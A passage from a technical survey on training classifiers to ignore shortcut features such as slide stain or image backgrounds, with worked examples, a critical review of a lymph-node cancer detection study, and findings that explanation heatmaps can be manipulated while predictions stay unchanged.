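Two other designs keep more of the image's information. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Adversarial Network for Disentangled Feature Learning*, added a generator that has to reconstruct images from the representation, and tested their network on faces and fonts. Meng, Pawlowski and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Disentanglement for Multi-task Learning with application to Fetal Ultrasound*, used two encoders, one for anatomy and one for the shadows that bones cast in ultrasound scans. Each encoder had an adversarial branch for the other's task. The training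 scans of one standard heart view contained no shadows. On shadowed scans of that view, the network recognised it 73.68% of the time, compared with 37.56% without the adversarial branches.

That gain came even though the anatomy encoder's output still contained information about shadows. A classifier using this output correctly identified 82% of shadowed scans and 68% of clear ones, an average of 75%. A classifier using the shadow encoder's output identified 59% and 88%, an average of 73%. Meng and colleagues conclude that perfect separation is probably infeasible, since a shadow depends on the anatomy that casts it.

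### Tasks that pull in different directions

An auxiliary task can harm the main one, an effect called negative transfer. In the worked update, if an auxiliary branch had a gradient of +0.7 on the core weight, against −0.5 from the main task, the sum would be +0.2, and the encoder would lose some of a feature that the main task needs. Graziani and colleagues attribute this harm to unrelated tasks sharing no good solution, so that training settles on one that is mediocre for both. They checked their choice of features by training a branch to predict random noise. In the first version of the work, this was the only single branch that gave no significant improvement over the ordinary network.

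A related task can also reduce accuracy if it is weighted too heavily. In Fuchs and colleagues' experiment with the 51% baseline, the auxiliary branch helped at weights between 0.5 and 16, but at much larger weights accuracy fell back to chance. Adding more branches can also make predictions worse. When Graziani and colleagues trained the branch for the number of nuclei together with the hospital branch, the predicted numbers of nuclei became less accurate than always guessing the average.

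### Why adversarial training is unstable

Auxiliary branches and the encoder all lower the same losses. With an adversarial branch there is no single quantity that every weight lowers, so training may never settle. A model with two weights shows the problem. Let the stain be $s=\pm1$, let the encoder output $es$, and let the branch compute the score $ues$. The branch's loss is $\log(1+e^{-ue})$, with the exponential's base distinct from the weight $e$, or more clearly $\log(1+\exp(-ue))$. With $q=1/(1+\exp(ue))$, the updates are

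$$u\leftarrow u+\eta q e,\qquad e\leftarrow e-\eta q u.$$

The encoder has removed the stain when $e=0$. But each step multiplies $u^2+e^2$ by $1+\eta^2q^2$, so the point $(u,e)$ never gets closer to the origin. It circles the origin, and $e$ keeps changing sign before the branch can adjust. The stain therefore stays in the representation most of the time.

Several remedies help the branch keep up with the encoder or limit the size of the steps. Meng and colleagues trained the adversarial branches five times for each encoder update. In the small model, this helps $u$ keep the same sign as $e$, in which case the encoder's update shrinks $e$. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), on synthetic speech, describes earlier work that capped the branch's gradient so that a single unusual example could not destabilise training. Deleting a concept direction from the representation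 avoids the contest between branch and encoder.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which trains language models to resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, compared gradient reversal with alternating phases, in which a classifier first learns to read the model's representations and the model then changes in response. Alternating worked better, and the paper suggests this is because the classifier and the main network need large gradients at opposite times. The equal-weights column above shows the same conflict. When the hospital is easy to read, the branch has little left to learn, but the encoder has the most to change.

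Increasing the adversarial branch's weight is risky. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that with a weight of 5 their tweet sentiment classifier stayed at chance accuracy (50%). With ten adversarial branches, they couldn't train the main task at all. Fuchs and colleagues found that at high weights the encoder pushed the branch's accuracy below 50%, which it can do only if it has information about the right answer. The main task's predictions also became more correlated with local stability again.

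### What a new classifier can recover

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether a feature is gone once an adversarial branch falls to chance accuracy. They trained networks to predict a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, with an adversarial branch for the author's race (inferred from location and dialect), gender or age. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversarial branch, to predict the attribute. Both values of each attribute were equally common, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

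| Main task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training (%) | New classifier, after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversarial branches themselves scored around 50%. For sentiment and race, the branch scored 49.0% when the new classifier scored 56.0%. On tweets that neither had seen in training, the new classifier scored 59.7%. New classifiers also recovered the attributes from the encoder's own training tweets, so overfitting doesn't explain the gap. Larger branches and higher weights helped only in some settings. Using five adversarial branches instead of one lowered the new classifier's score from 56.0% to 54.8%.

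Fuchs and colleagues ran a similar test by freezing the encoder after adversarial training and letting the stethoscope continue to learn. It soon predicted local stability as accurately as a probe on an ordinary network. They conclude that the encoder had kept the information but made it harder to extract by constantly shifting the representation, much as $e$ does in the two-weight model. Graziani and colleagues report that the accuracy of their hospital branch fell from 0.53 to 0.29 during training. That drop was measured on the adversarial branch itself, so it could overstate how much information the encoder lost.

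Linear branches can also miss a feature that the representation encodes nonlinearly. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, $z_1=sr$ and $z_2=r$, where $s$ is the stain and $r$ is a random sign. No linear classifier can predict $s$ from them, but their product is exactly $s$. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found something like this in networks that had learned to suppress a feature. Linear probes were near chance, but a classifier built from decision trees still reached an AUC of about 0.72, down from 0.93 before suppression. Adding a little noise to the representation reduced the trees to chance as well, so the remaining signal was fragile.

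Recent tests of removal methods had similar results to the older ones. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) used adversarial branches to try to remove certain attributes from models that predict age. A new classifier could still recover those attributes, though in most cases its accuracy fell as the adversarial weight increased. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) examined several methods for removing shortcuts, and its probes gave little evidence that any of them had deleted the feature.

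If a developer wants better predictions, leftover information about the undesired feature matters less than it seems. The block-tower network became much more accurate on hard images even though its encoder still held the shortcut. *BiasFlow* (2026) also distinguishes encoding a feature from relying on it. Its method, a penalty on the shared layers, raised accuracy on images with shifted watermarks from 52.6% to 75.6% and left ordinary accuracy at 76.0%. The leftover information is a failure if the goal is privacy or a guarantee that no later classifier can use the feature.

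### The cost of complete removal

Suppose that adversarial training did work perfectly, so that representations from two hospitals had exactly the same distribution. The classifier would then predict tumour equally often in both. But the true tumour rates at two of Graziani and colleagues' hospitals were about 21% and 6%. If the classifier predicts tumour in a share $q$ of patches, its error is at least $|q-0.21|$ at the first hospital and at least $|q-0.06|$ at the second. Whatever the value of $q$,

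$$\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\geq|q-0.21|+|q-0.06|\geq0.15.$$

The two error rates must add up to at least 15 percentage points, even if a perfect classifier exists for the original images. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a limit of this kind for demographic groups. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), Zhao and colleagues give a version that also covers partial removal:

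$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\geq\frac12\left(d(Y_S,Y_T)-d(Z_S,Z_T)\right)^2.$$

Here $S$ is the source of the training labels, $T$ is the target where the model will be used, and $d$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies when the labels $Y$ differ at least as much between source and target as the representations $Z$ do. It is looser than the simple argument's bound and gives about 2 points for the two hospitals.

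Equal label rates don't guarantee success either. Zhao and colleagues construct a source with inputs between −1 and 0 and a target with inputs between 1 and 2. The upper half of the source range and the lower half of the target range have label 1, and the rest have label 0. Giving label 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies both perfectly. An encoder that adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs makes the two distributions identical. But each encoded point then has opposite labels in the source and the target, so any classifier's error rates on the source and target add up to 100%.

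They also trained Ganin and colleagues' network to recognise handwritten digits and house numbers, using labels from one collection (the source) and testing on another (the target), where some digits were more or less common than in the source. Accuracy on the target peaked in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source's training data kept rising. A developer without labels from the target would not see the decline.

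One way to avoid the forced error is to remove information about the hospital separately within each class, so that a branch can't predict the hospital among tumour patches or among healthy ones. The classifier can then predict tumour more often at the hospital with more tumour patches. In fairness research, the corresponding requirement on predictions is equalized odds, meaning that both groups have the same true positive and false positive rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses it alongside accuracy parity, which requires only equal error rates. A perfect classifier satisfies both, even when the groups have different rates of the condition. Zhao and Gordon suggest another approach, reweighting the training examples so that the groups have equal rates of the condition while the network learns its representation.

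Neither approach works if the shortcut holds in every training example. If all waterbirds are on water and all landbirds on land, no class contains both backgrounds, and reweighting has no exceptions to upweight. Removing all information about the background would then also remove information about the bird's type. The correlation was also perfect in Fuchs and colleagues' easy towers, but the adversarial branch's training data included hard images, which supplied the missing exceptions.

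## A worked case: detecting breast cancer in lymph node tissue

Breast cancer often spreads to nearby lymph nodes, so pathologists examine slices of these nodes for tumour cells. Graziani and colleagues trained their network on this task and reported the results in a preprint in August 2020 and a revised journal paper in June 2023. Both papers found that extra branches improved tumour detection, but they differ on which branch helped most at a new hospital. The journal paper also includes measurements that help check whether the features themselves caused the improvement.

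### Data and labels

Both papers use Camelyon16 and Camelyon17, public collections of scanned lymph node slides in which specialists outlined tumour regions. The journal paper adds PanNuke, a collection of tissue images with outlined nuclei. The researchers cut small patches from the slides, and the network classifies each patch as tumour or non-tumour. Graziani and colleagues divided the preprint's data as follows.

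| Set | Tumour patches | Other patches | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18,268 | 120,015 | 244 |
| Validation | 1,000 | 820 | 2 |
| Internal test | 1,499 | 1,215 | 4 |
| External test | 500 | 500 | 1 |

The external test set is meant to measure how the network performs at a new hospital. In the preprint, it came from a single slide made at a hospital that supplied no training slides. The journal paper's external set also has 1,000 patches from one hospital.

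The desired features were the area of the nuclei, the number of nuclei and the texture contrast, which is a standard measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ in brightness. In the preprint, a segmentation network outlined the nuclei, and software measured and counted them and computed the contrast directly from the pixels. The undesired feature was the hospital that made the slide, used as a proxy for the stain. Camelyon17 records the hospital, but Camelyon16 combines slides from two hospitals without recording which slide came from which, so all its slides shared one hospital label.

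No pathologist had to label these features by hand, which makes the method easy to apply, but the labels may contain errors. A segmentation network can make different mistakes on different stains, and the nuclei count would then carry some information about the hospital.

In the preprint, the researchers kept the encoder's early layers fixed and trained only the top four convolutional layers and the layers above them.

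### The reported gains

In the preprint, encouraging texture contrast and nuclei count together gave the best result on the internal test set, raising the average AUC over ten trainings from 0.839 to 0.864. On the external set, almost all of the gain came with the hospital branch, which alone raised the AUC from 0.9067 to 0.9228. A branch for nuclei area alone reached only 0.9076, and the two branches together reached 0.9259.

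The journal paper, which used learned loss weights, had a different result. Graziani and colleagues raised the external AUC from 0.868 to 0.890 with a branch for nuclei count. With all branches active, the internal AUC rose from 0.819 to 0.874. The learned weights mattered, since one combination with equal weights did slightly worse than guessing on the external set.

Graziani and colleagues attribute the gains to expert knowledge. On this reading, the network detects tumours better because it has learned the features pathologists use and stopped using the stain. Testing this requires comparing the network with one that has an extra branch but receives no expert knowledge.

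### A branch that predicts noise

The network with a random-noise branch serves this purpose. The table compares it with the journal paper's guided networks.

| Test set | Ordinary network (AUC) | Noise branch (AUC) | Guided network (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 0.819 | 0.834 | 0.874 (all branches) |
| External | 0.868 | 0.879 | 0.890 (nuclei count) |

On the external set, the noise branch raised the AUC by 0.011, half as much as the nuclei count branch (0.022). On the internal set, its gain was about a quarter of the gain from all branches. The overall AUC was 0.819 for the noise network and 0.824 for the best network, so expert knowledge added only 0.005. An overall AUC can be lower than both the internal and external AUCs if it ranks patches from all hospitals together, because a network may give higher scores to patches from one hospital. The overall figure therefore matters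 to anyone who wants to use the same decision threshold at every hospital.

Random numbers contain no information about tumours, so the noise branch must have helped in some other way. Its gradients may have acted as a regulariser, disturbing the encoder enough to stop it from overfitting the training data. The learned loss weights may also have helped, since they change how strongly the tumour loss affects the encoder even if the other branch provides no useful information.

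In the preprint's comparison, the noise branch brought no significant gain, but Graziani and colleagues multiplied its gradient by 1 and the gradient of each single feature branch by 10. The noise and feature branches therefore differed in the strength of the task as well as its content, and a feature branch with a weight of 1 might not have helped either.

### What the network had learned about nuclei

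Linear probes could already read the nuclei count from the ordinary network, so the nuclei count branch may not have worked by adding information about nuclei. Graziani and colleagues report the probes' performance as $R^2$, which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. The $R^2$ was 0.85 for the ordinary network and 0.88 after guidance.

The network had thus learned nearly all of this from tumour labels alone. The branch may still have changed how much the tumour prediction relies on the count, but a probe cannot detect that.

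When the researchers combined several branches, the $R^2$ for nuclei count fell to about −0.63, so the squared error was 1.63 times that of always guessing the average. The encoder may still have encoded the count, because a branch that gave the right answer plus a constant error of 1.28 standard deviations would have the same $R^2$, and a new probe could correct the offset. But the result undermines the explanation that combined training works because the network learns to predict all the desired features at once.

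There is better evidence that the hospital branch worked as intended. Its accuracy fell by nearly half during training, although a new classifier might recover more information about the hospital. The branch also produced the preprint's clearest gain at a new hospital. The noise branch is not quite the right control for the hospital branch because its gradient was not reversed. A closer control would reverse the gradient of a branch that predicts shuffled hospital labels.

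### One hospital, and perhaps not a new one

The external gains are small for a test set of this size. If the preprint's 1,000 external patches were independent, an AUC of 0.91 would have a standard error of about 0.010 from sampling alone, compared with a gain of 0.016. Testing both networks on the same patches makes the estimated difference between them more precise. But patches from one slide resemble each other, and adding more of them wouldn't show how the result varies between patients. The preprint's p-values, such as 0.0002 for the internal gain, compare repeated trainings with different starting weights, so they are evidence that the gain was consistent on these slides, but not that it would hold across patients.

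In the preprint, Graziani and colleagues also trained the extra branches on the test images, which could adapt the encoder to the new hospital's stain. Some of the gain could therefore come from access to these images, and predicting a different feature on them might have produced that part of the gain too. The method is legitimate if a hospital can supply unlabelled slides in advance, but it does not test how the network would perform at a hospital whose slides it has never processed.

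These results support a narrower claim than the one Graziani and colleagues make. Extra branches improved tumour detection on the available test sets, and the guided networks did better than the noise network. The content of the features can account for at most the difference between the guided and noise networks, which is between 0.005 and 0.011 outside the internal test set. The evidence doesn't establish that learning about nuclei caused even that much of the improvement.

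### Gradient reversal on all five hospitals

Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of gradient reversal on data from the same source. In *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, they compared 30 training methods on 455,953 patches from Camelyon17. They held out each of the five hospitals in turn, trained on the other four, and ran each method nine times per hospital with varying settings. They repeated the experiment with 1% of the patches. The table shows the average accuracy at the held-out hospital.

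| Training method | All patches (%) | 1% of patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.6 | 88.2 |
| Gradient reversal against the hospital | 91.8 | 84.9 |
| Gradient reversal that takes the class into account | 91.6 | 88.9 |
| Random changes to the stain colours | 96.4 | 90.2 |

Plain gradient reversal lowered accuracy by more than three points in both experiments. Unequal tumour rates cannot explain the drop, because every hospital in this version of the data has as many tumour patches as healthy ones. Instability is a more likely reason, since the results of both gradient reversal methods varied considerably between held-out hospitals. More careful tuning might have reduced the drop.

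On two other tasks, where the held-out groups were types of tumour rather than hospitals, gradient reversal and ordinary training were closer. Gradient reversal had an accuracy of 79.2% against 79.1% for ordinary training at recognising dividing cells, and 78.1% against 76.8% at detecting tumours of several organs. On average F1 score across all three tasks, which balances missed cases against false alarms, gradient reversal ranked 27th of the 30 methods and ordinary training 17th.

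Stain augmentation, which randomly changes the stain colours during training, serves the same purpose as the hospital branch. It trains the network on images whose colours change while their labels stay the same, and it needs neither hospital labels nor a second objective that conflicts with the first. In the preprint, Graziani and colleagues compared their method with a network trained with intensive data augmentation, and the combination of contrast and count did better on the internal test set. The larger benchmark did not include branches for nuclei features, so its results are relevant only to the adversarial half of their method.

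*MorphGen* (2025) comes closer to encouraging desired features, because it uses the shape and structure of cells to guide training. Trained on one Camelyon17 hospital at a time, it averaged 95.4%, compared with 62.4% for ordinary training. Ordinary training with augmentation reached 85.5%, so augmentation alone accounts for 23 of the 33 points gained over ordinary training.

### Foundation models and hospital differences

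Many pathology classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large encoder pretrained on many slides, but this has not removed the problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such models and found that all of them strongly encode which hospital a slide came from.

Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, applied gradient reversal to eleven pretrained encoders. The encoders stayed fixed, and Zhang trained a small network on top of each to classify two types of breast cancer while hiding which hospital each slide came from. For the encoder UNI, the AUC for predicting the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58. Accuracy on the cancer types changed by between −1 and +3 percentage points across the encoders. The training and test slides came from the same four hospitals, so the experiment shows that the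 method can hide the hospital with little loss of accuracy, but does not test whether this helps on slides from a new hospital. A follow-up, *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026), reports that disease classification held steady or improved, particularly on data from outside the training hospitals. *AdvDINO* uses gradient reversal earlier, while pretraining an encoder on more than 5.46 million image tiles of lung cancer, and reports that the improved robustness extended to a breast cancer cohort.

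Other recent methods avoid the contest between encoder and adversary. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, penalise a distance between the hospitals' representations. For two hospitals $a$ and $b$ and $C$ classes, the penalty has the form

$$D=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left\|\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\mid c,a]-\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\mid c,b]\right\|^2,$$

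where $\phi$ maps each representation $z$ to a larger set of features, so that equal averages imply similar distributions. Comparing the hospitals within each class allows them to have different rates of disease. Both the penalty and the classification loss fall as training succeeds.

They trained on lung cancer patches from four hospitals and tested on hospitals that had supplied no training data. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 83.8% with one foundation model and from 80.5% to 82.5% with another. When they trained on labelled images from one hospital and unlabelled images from the target hospital, the gains were 6.0 and 8.1 points. These gains shrank to 1.7 and 2.5 points when 70% of the target's patches belonged to one class. The two experiments used different numbers of training hospitals, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that access to the target's images can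 add several points. The preprint's use of test images is therefore a serious alternative explanation for its external gain.

If several scans of the same tissue exist, training can use them directly. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used a public set of tissue samples prepared with 13 stains and scanned on seven scanners. Its training objective pulls together the representations of the same spot under different conditions and pushes apart those of different spots. This needs no disease labels. The stain and scanner vary across these images while the tissue stays nearly the same, which is not true of the Camelyon slides.

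The study measured success with a robustness index, $SO/(SO+OS)$. Among each patch's nearest neighbours, $SO$ is the number with the same class but a different hospital, and $OS$ is the number with a different class but the same hospital. The index rose from 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91 across seven foundation models. The researchers had also used this index to decide when to stop training, which favours their method on this measure. Nearest-neighbour classification accuracy on the same data changed by at most half a point, but all seven models improved on a separate set of 38 slide classification tasks.

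A network that withstands stain differences may still fail at a new hospital. Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, trained networks to ignore simulated stain differences and reached an AUC of 0.906 on held-out simulated hospitals. But every method they tested fell to chance level on 150 patients from other institutions. They attribute the failure to the scale of the new images, which showed a different field of view.

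## Penalising the use of marked input regions

Training an extra branch requires a value of the undesired feature for every image used to train it. If the feature occupies a particular region of the image, as a metal token does on an X-ray, a developer can also mark that region with a mask and penalise the network for responding to it. Ross and colleagues did this in 2017 by penalising input gradients in that region. Most later methods keep the masks but change how they measure or prevent the response.

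### The three terms of the loss

Let $x_{nd}$ be input $d$ of example $n$, and let $\hat y_{nk}$ be the probability that the network gives to class $k$. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 where an input should be irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. With $\theta_i$ for the network's weights, the loss is

$$L=\sum_{n,k}-y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\right)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

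The first term is the usual prediction loss. The second takes the gradient of the summed log-probabilities with respect to each input, keeps only the masked inputs and squares the result, so it penalises influence in either direction. The third is weight decay, which keeps the weights small. An image without a mask has $A=0$ and adds nothing to the second term, so the developer doesn't have to mask every image.

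Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs but do not try to enlarge those of relevant ones. The gradient for an irrelevant input should be zero, but nobody knows in advance how large it should be for a relevant input. It should often be small, because a slight change to a clear picture of a waterbird should hardly affect the prediction. They also chose to use a penalty rather than delete the marked region because human masks can be imprecise.

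In the two-feature bird model, the summed log-probabilities are $\log p+\log(1-p)$, and their derivative with respect to the score $s$ is $1-2p$. If the developer masks the background $x_2$, each example adds

$$\left(w_2(1-2p)\right)^2$$

to the second term, before multiplication by $\lambda_1$. At a margin of 4, the squared factor $(1-2p)^2$ is 0.93.

| Weights $(w_1,w_2)$ | Prediction loss | Penalty |
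|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.018 | 3.7 |
| (4, 0) | 0.018 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | 0.018 | 14.9 |

At the decision boundary, $p$ is 0.5 and the penalty is zero whatever the value of $w_2$. The model with weights (2, 2) is at this boundary for a photograph of a waterbird on land, so the penalty is zero even though the background harms the prediction. With more than two classes, the same happens wherever all classes are equally probable. This matters little during training if the network is confident about its training images, but a low penalty on an image the network is uncertain about is not evidence that it ignores the masked region.

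Developers usually choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on held-out data. That fails here because a model that relies on the shortcut scores better on held-out data containing the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In their test, being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger value outweighed the prediction loss so heavily that the network did no better than guessing.

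### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues trained a small network, with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, to sort colour images of 5 × 5 pixels into two classes. Either of two rules could separate the classes. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours, and in the other class neither was true. The network usually learned the corner rule. Switching it to the other rule took masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 masks were enough if every training batch included masked images. Over a wide range of settings in between, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

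For a second test, they joined records from a breast cancer dataset to measurements of iris flowers, so that the flower's species always matched the diagnosis. The network classified 92% of test records correctly, and 81% when the flower measurements were missing. When trained with a penalty for using those measurements, it did almost equally well with and without them.

The third test, Decoy MNIST, added a grey square to a corner of each handwritten-digit image. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on ordinary digits. Penalising the network for using the squares restored accuracy to the ordinary level. The conditions were favourable, because the masks marked the squares exactly and the squares never overlapped with the digit.

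They also proposed a variant for developers who have no masks. It trains a network, marks the inputs whose gradients are at least 67% of the largest, and trains a second network that is penalised for using them. Each further round adds to the mask. On the colour images, the first two networks learned the two rules, and the third learned nothing useful. On the digits, one round was enough to recover ordinary accuracy, though some later networks went back to using the grey squares. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the important words changed from round to round and test accuracy was unstable. Someone who knows the subject still has to choose among the networks, since all of them may fit the training data.

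### Other ways to measure influence

An input gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of the whole feature. With weights (2, 2) and a margin of 4, the gradient of the bird model's probability with respect to the background is only 0.035, because the probability curve is nearly flat there. Yet flipping the background lowers the probability by 0.48. Using log-probabilities avoids this problem in a logistic model, but units inside a deep network can also have flat regions, where the gradient is zero.

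*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaces the gradient with contextual decomposition, which splits the activations at every layer into a part that comes from a chosen group of inputs and a part that comes from everything else. The output scores are then $g(x)=\beta(x)+\gamma(x)$, where $\beta$ is the group's contribution and $\gamma$ is the rest. The loss penalises the distance between $\beta$ and a target, which is zero for an undesired feature. Because the forward pass computes $\beta$, training doesn't have to differentiate a gradient, which saves memory.

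They tested it on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers did. Software found the patches by their colour. On test images without patches, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89, while the older input-gradient penalty lowered it to 0.75. The comparison disadvantages the input-gradient penalty, which needed so much memory that they could try few settings. Leaving the images with patches out of the training set was simpler and did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.88.

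The advantage is clearer when the shortcut occupies the same pixels as the digit. In another experiment, each digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were inverted in the test images. A single pixel shows colour but not shape, so Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels. This raised accuracy from 0.2% to only 31.0%, but the input-gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. On Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut stays in the corners, the two penalties did about equally well (97.2% and 99.0%).

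The same loss can also encourage a feature. Rieger and colleagues trained a model to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and used the loss to increase the importance it gave to race and its interactions with other inputs. The model then wrongly flagged 39% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, down from 47%, and 20% of white defendants who did not reoffend, down from 22%. Removing race from the inputs had less effect, giving rates of 44% and 23%, because other inputs, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups.

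Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, dealt with flat regions by averaging gradients along a path. Their attribution, called expected gradients, is

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

where $x'$ is a random training example and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The attributions of all inputs add up to the difference between the output for $x$ and the average output. In the bird model with weights (2, 2), moving from a landbird on land to a waterbird on water raises the probability of "waterbird" by 0.96, and this method gives the background half of that, 0.48. One random $x'$ per image at each step is enough for training, because the errors average out over many steps.

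An attribution prior is any penalty on attributions that expresses what a developer expects of them, so it doesn't need a mask. For example, Erion and colleagues penalised differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this more than doubled accuracy on images with strong added noise, while the same prior on plain gradients didn't give this robustness. But accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. When they limited that loss to one percentage point, the gain in robustness was modest. They also dispute the claim that contextual decomposition trains much faster than their method, and attribute the difference to errors in how Rieger's team reimplemented their method.

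Shao, Skryagin and colleagues used influence functions in *Right for Better Reasons* (2021). These are a statistical tool for estimating how a trained model would change if one training example changed slightly. The full calculation inverts a matrix of second derivatives over all the weights. They replaced that matrix with the identity, which leaves $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L$, multiplied the result by the input gradient, and penalised the square of the product inside the mask.

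They tried this on two tasks. The first was telling horses from dogs, using the horse photographs with source tags that Lapuschkin and colleagues had examined. The second was classifying leaves as healthy or diseased, which a network had done partly from the background. They then randomised either the marked region of each test image or everything outside it. A model that ignores the marked region should do well when that region is randomised and badly when the rest of the image is.

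| Test images | Ordinary training (%) | Input-gradient penalty (%) | Influence penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and dogs, marked region randomised | 71 | 81 | 84 |
| Horses and dogs, everything else randomised | 74 | 65 | 76 |
| Leaves, marked region randomised | 50 | 54 | 62 |
| Leaves, everything else randomised | 70 | 54 | 51 |

The influence penalty gave the best accuracy whenever the marked region was useless. On the leaves, it also reduced the use of the background to almost nothing, with accuracy from the background close to the roughly 50% that guessing gives. On the horses and dogs, the network still classified 76% of the images correctly from the marked region, slightly more than before. It had learned to use the animals better but still used the tags.

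### Clean heatmaps, unchanged predictions

All these methods train a network to change its explanation, and a network can do that without changing its predictions. Replace the score $2x_1+2x_2$ in the bird model with

$$s=2x_1+3x_2-x_2^3.$$

When $x_2$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the last two terms sum to $2x_2$, so the new model has the same output as the old one on every photograph. But the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $3-3x_2^2$, which is zero at both values, so the penalty falls from 3.7 to 0 even though flipping the background does as much harm as before.

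Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, deliberately produced this effect in large image classifiers to make their heatmaps misleading. Like the loss above, theirs added a penalty on the heatmap to the prediction loss. In one experiment, they penalised the pixels that a network's heatmap had originally rated highest. The new heatmaps highlighted other parts of the images, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 74.4% to 73.1%. They then tested which pixels the manipulated network used by disturbing them in order of importance. Using the original heatmap's order harmed this network as much as it had harmed the original one, while using the new heatmap's order did less harm than disturbing pixels at random, which showed that the network was still using the old regions. With the same technique, they hid the influence of race and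 sex in a model that predicts income.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that if the data occupy only a small part of the input space, any classifier can be replaced by one with the same outputs on all realistic data and a gradient map close to any chosen one. Most combinations of pixel values don't look like photographs, so realistic images form a surface with far fewer dimensions $d$ than the number of pixels $D$. The data determine the classifier's outputs on this surface but not its gradients in directions that leave it. The new classifier's gradient map can therefore match the chosen one with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$, after suitable scaling.

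The simplest example from Anders and colleagues is a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds an input for taxes, which are always 40% of income, and then adds $1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{taxes}})$ to the score. This term is always zero, so no decision changes, but the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Only money now appears to matter. They also trained image classifiers whose heatmaps showed the number 42 for every image, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single manipulated network gave misleading heatmaps under three gradient-based methods, including one that averages gradients along a path.

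As a defence, they suggest keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data surface, because the data determine that part. This helps an auditor but not a developer who wants to remove a perfect shortcut. In the bird training data, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, so the surface is the line along $(1,1)$. Projecting the gradients of the (2, 2) and (4, 0) models onto that line gives $(2,2)$ for both, so a penalty on the projected gradients cannot distinguish the two models.

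These experiments show that training on a heatmap can change the heatmap with little effect on the predictions, but they don't show that this is usual. In the tests on digits and flowers, the input-gradient penalty did change the predictions. The risk of this is probably greater when a developer fine-tunes a network that already relies on a shortcut, as Heo, Joo and Moon did, because a small change to the gradients may be easier to learn than a new way of classifying. In either case, if a network was trained against heatmaps, a cleaner heatmap is weak evidence about its behaviour.

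### Changing the region instead of penalising a gradient

The disguised bird model fails as soon as someone changes the background and looks at the prediction. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, made this part of training. With $m$ for the mask and $\ell$ for the prediction loss, they minimise

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\alpha\max_{|\epsilon_d|\leq\kappa}\ell(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),y),$$

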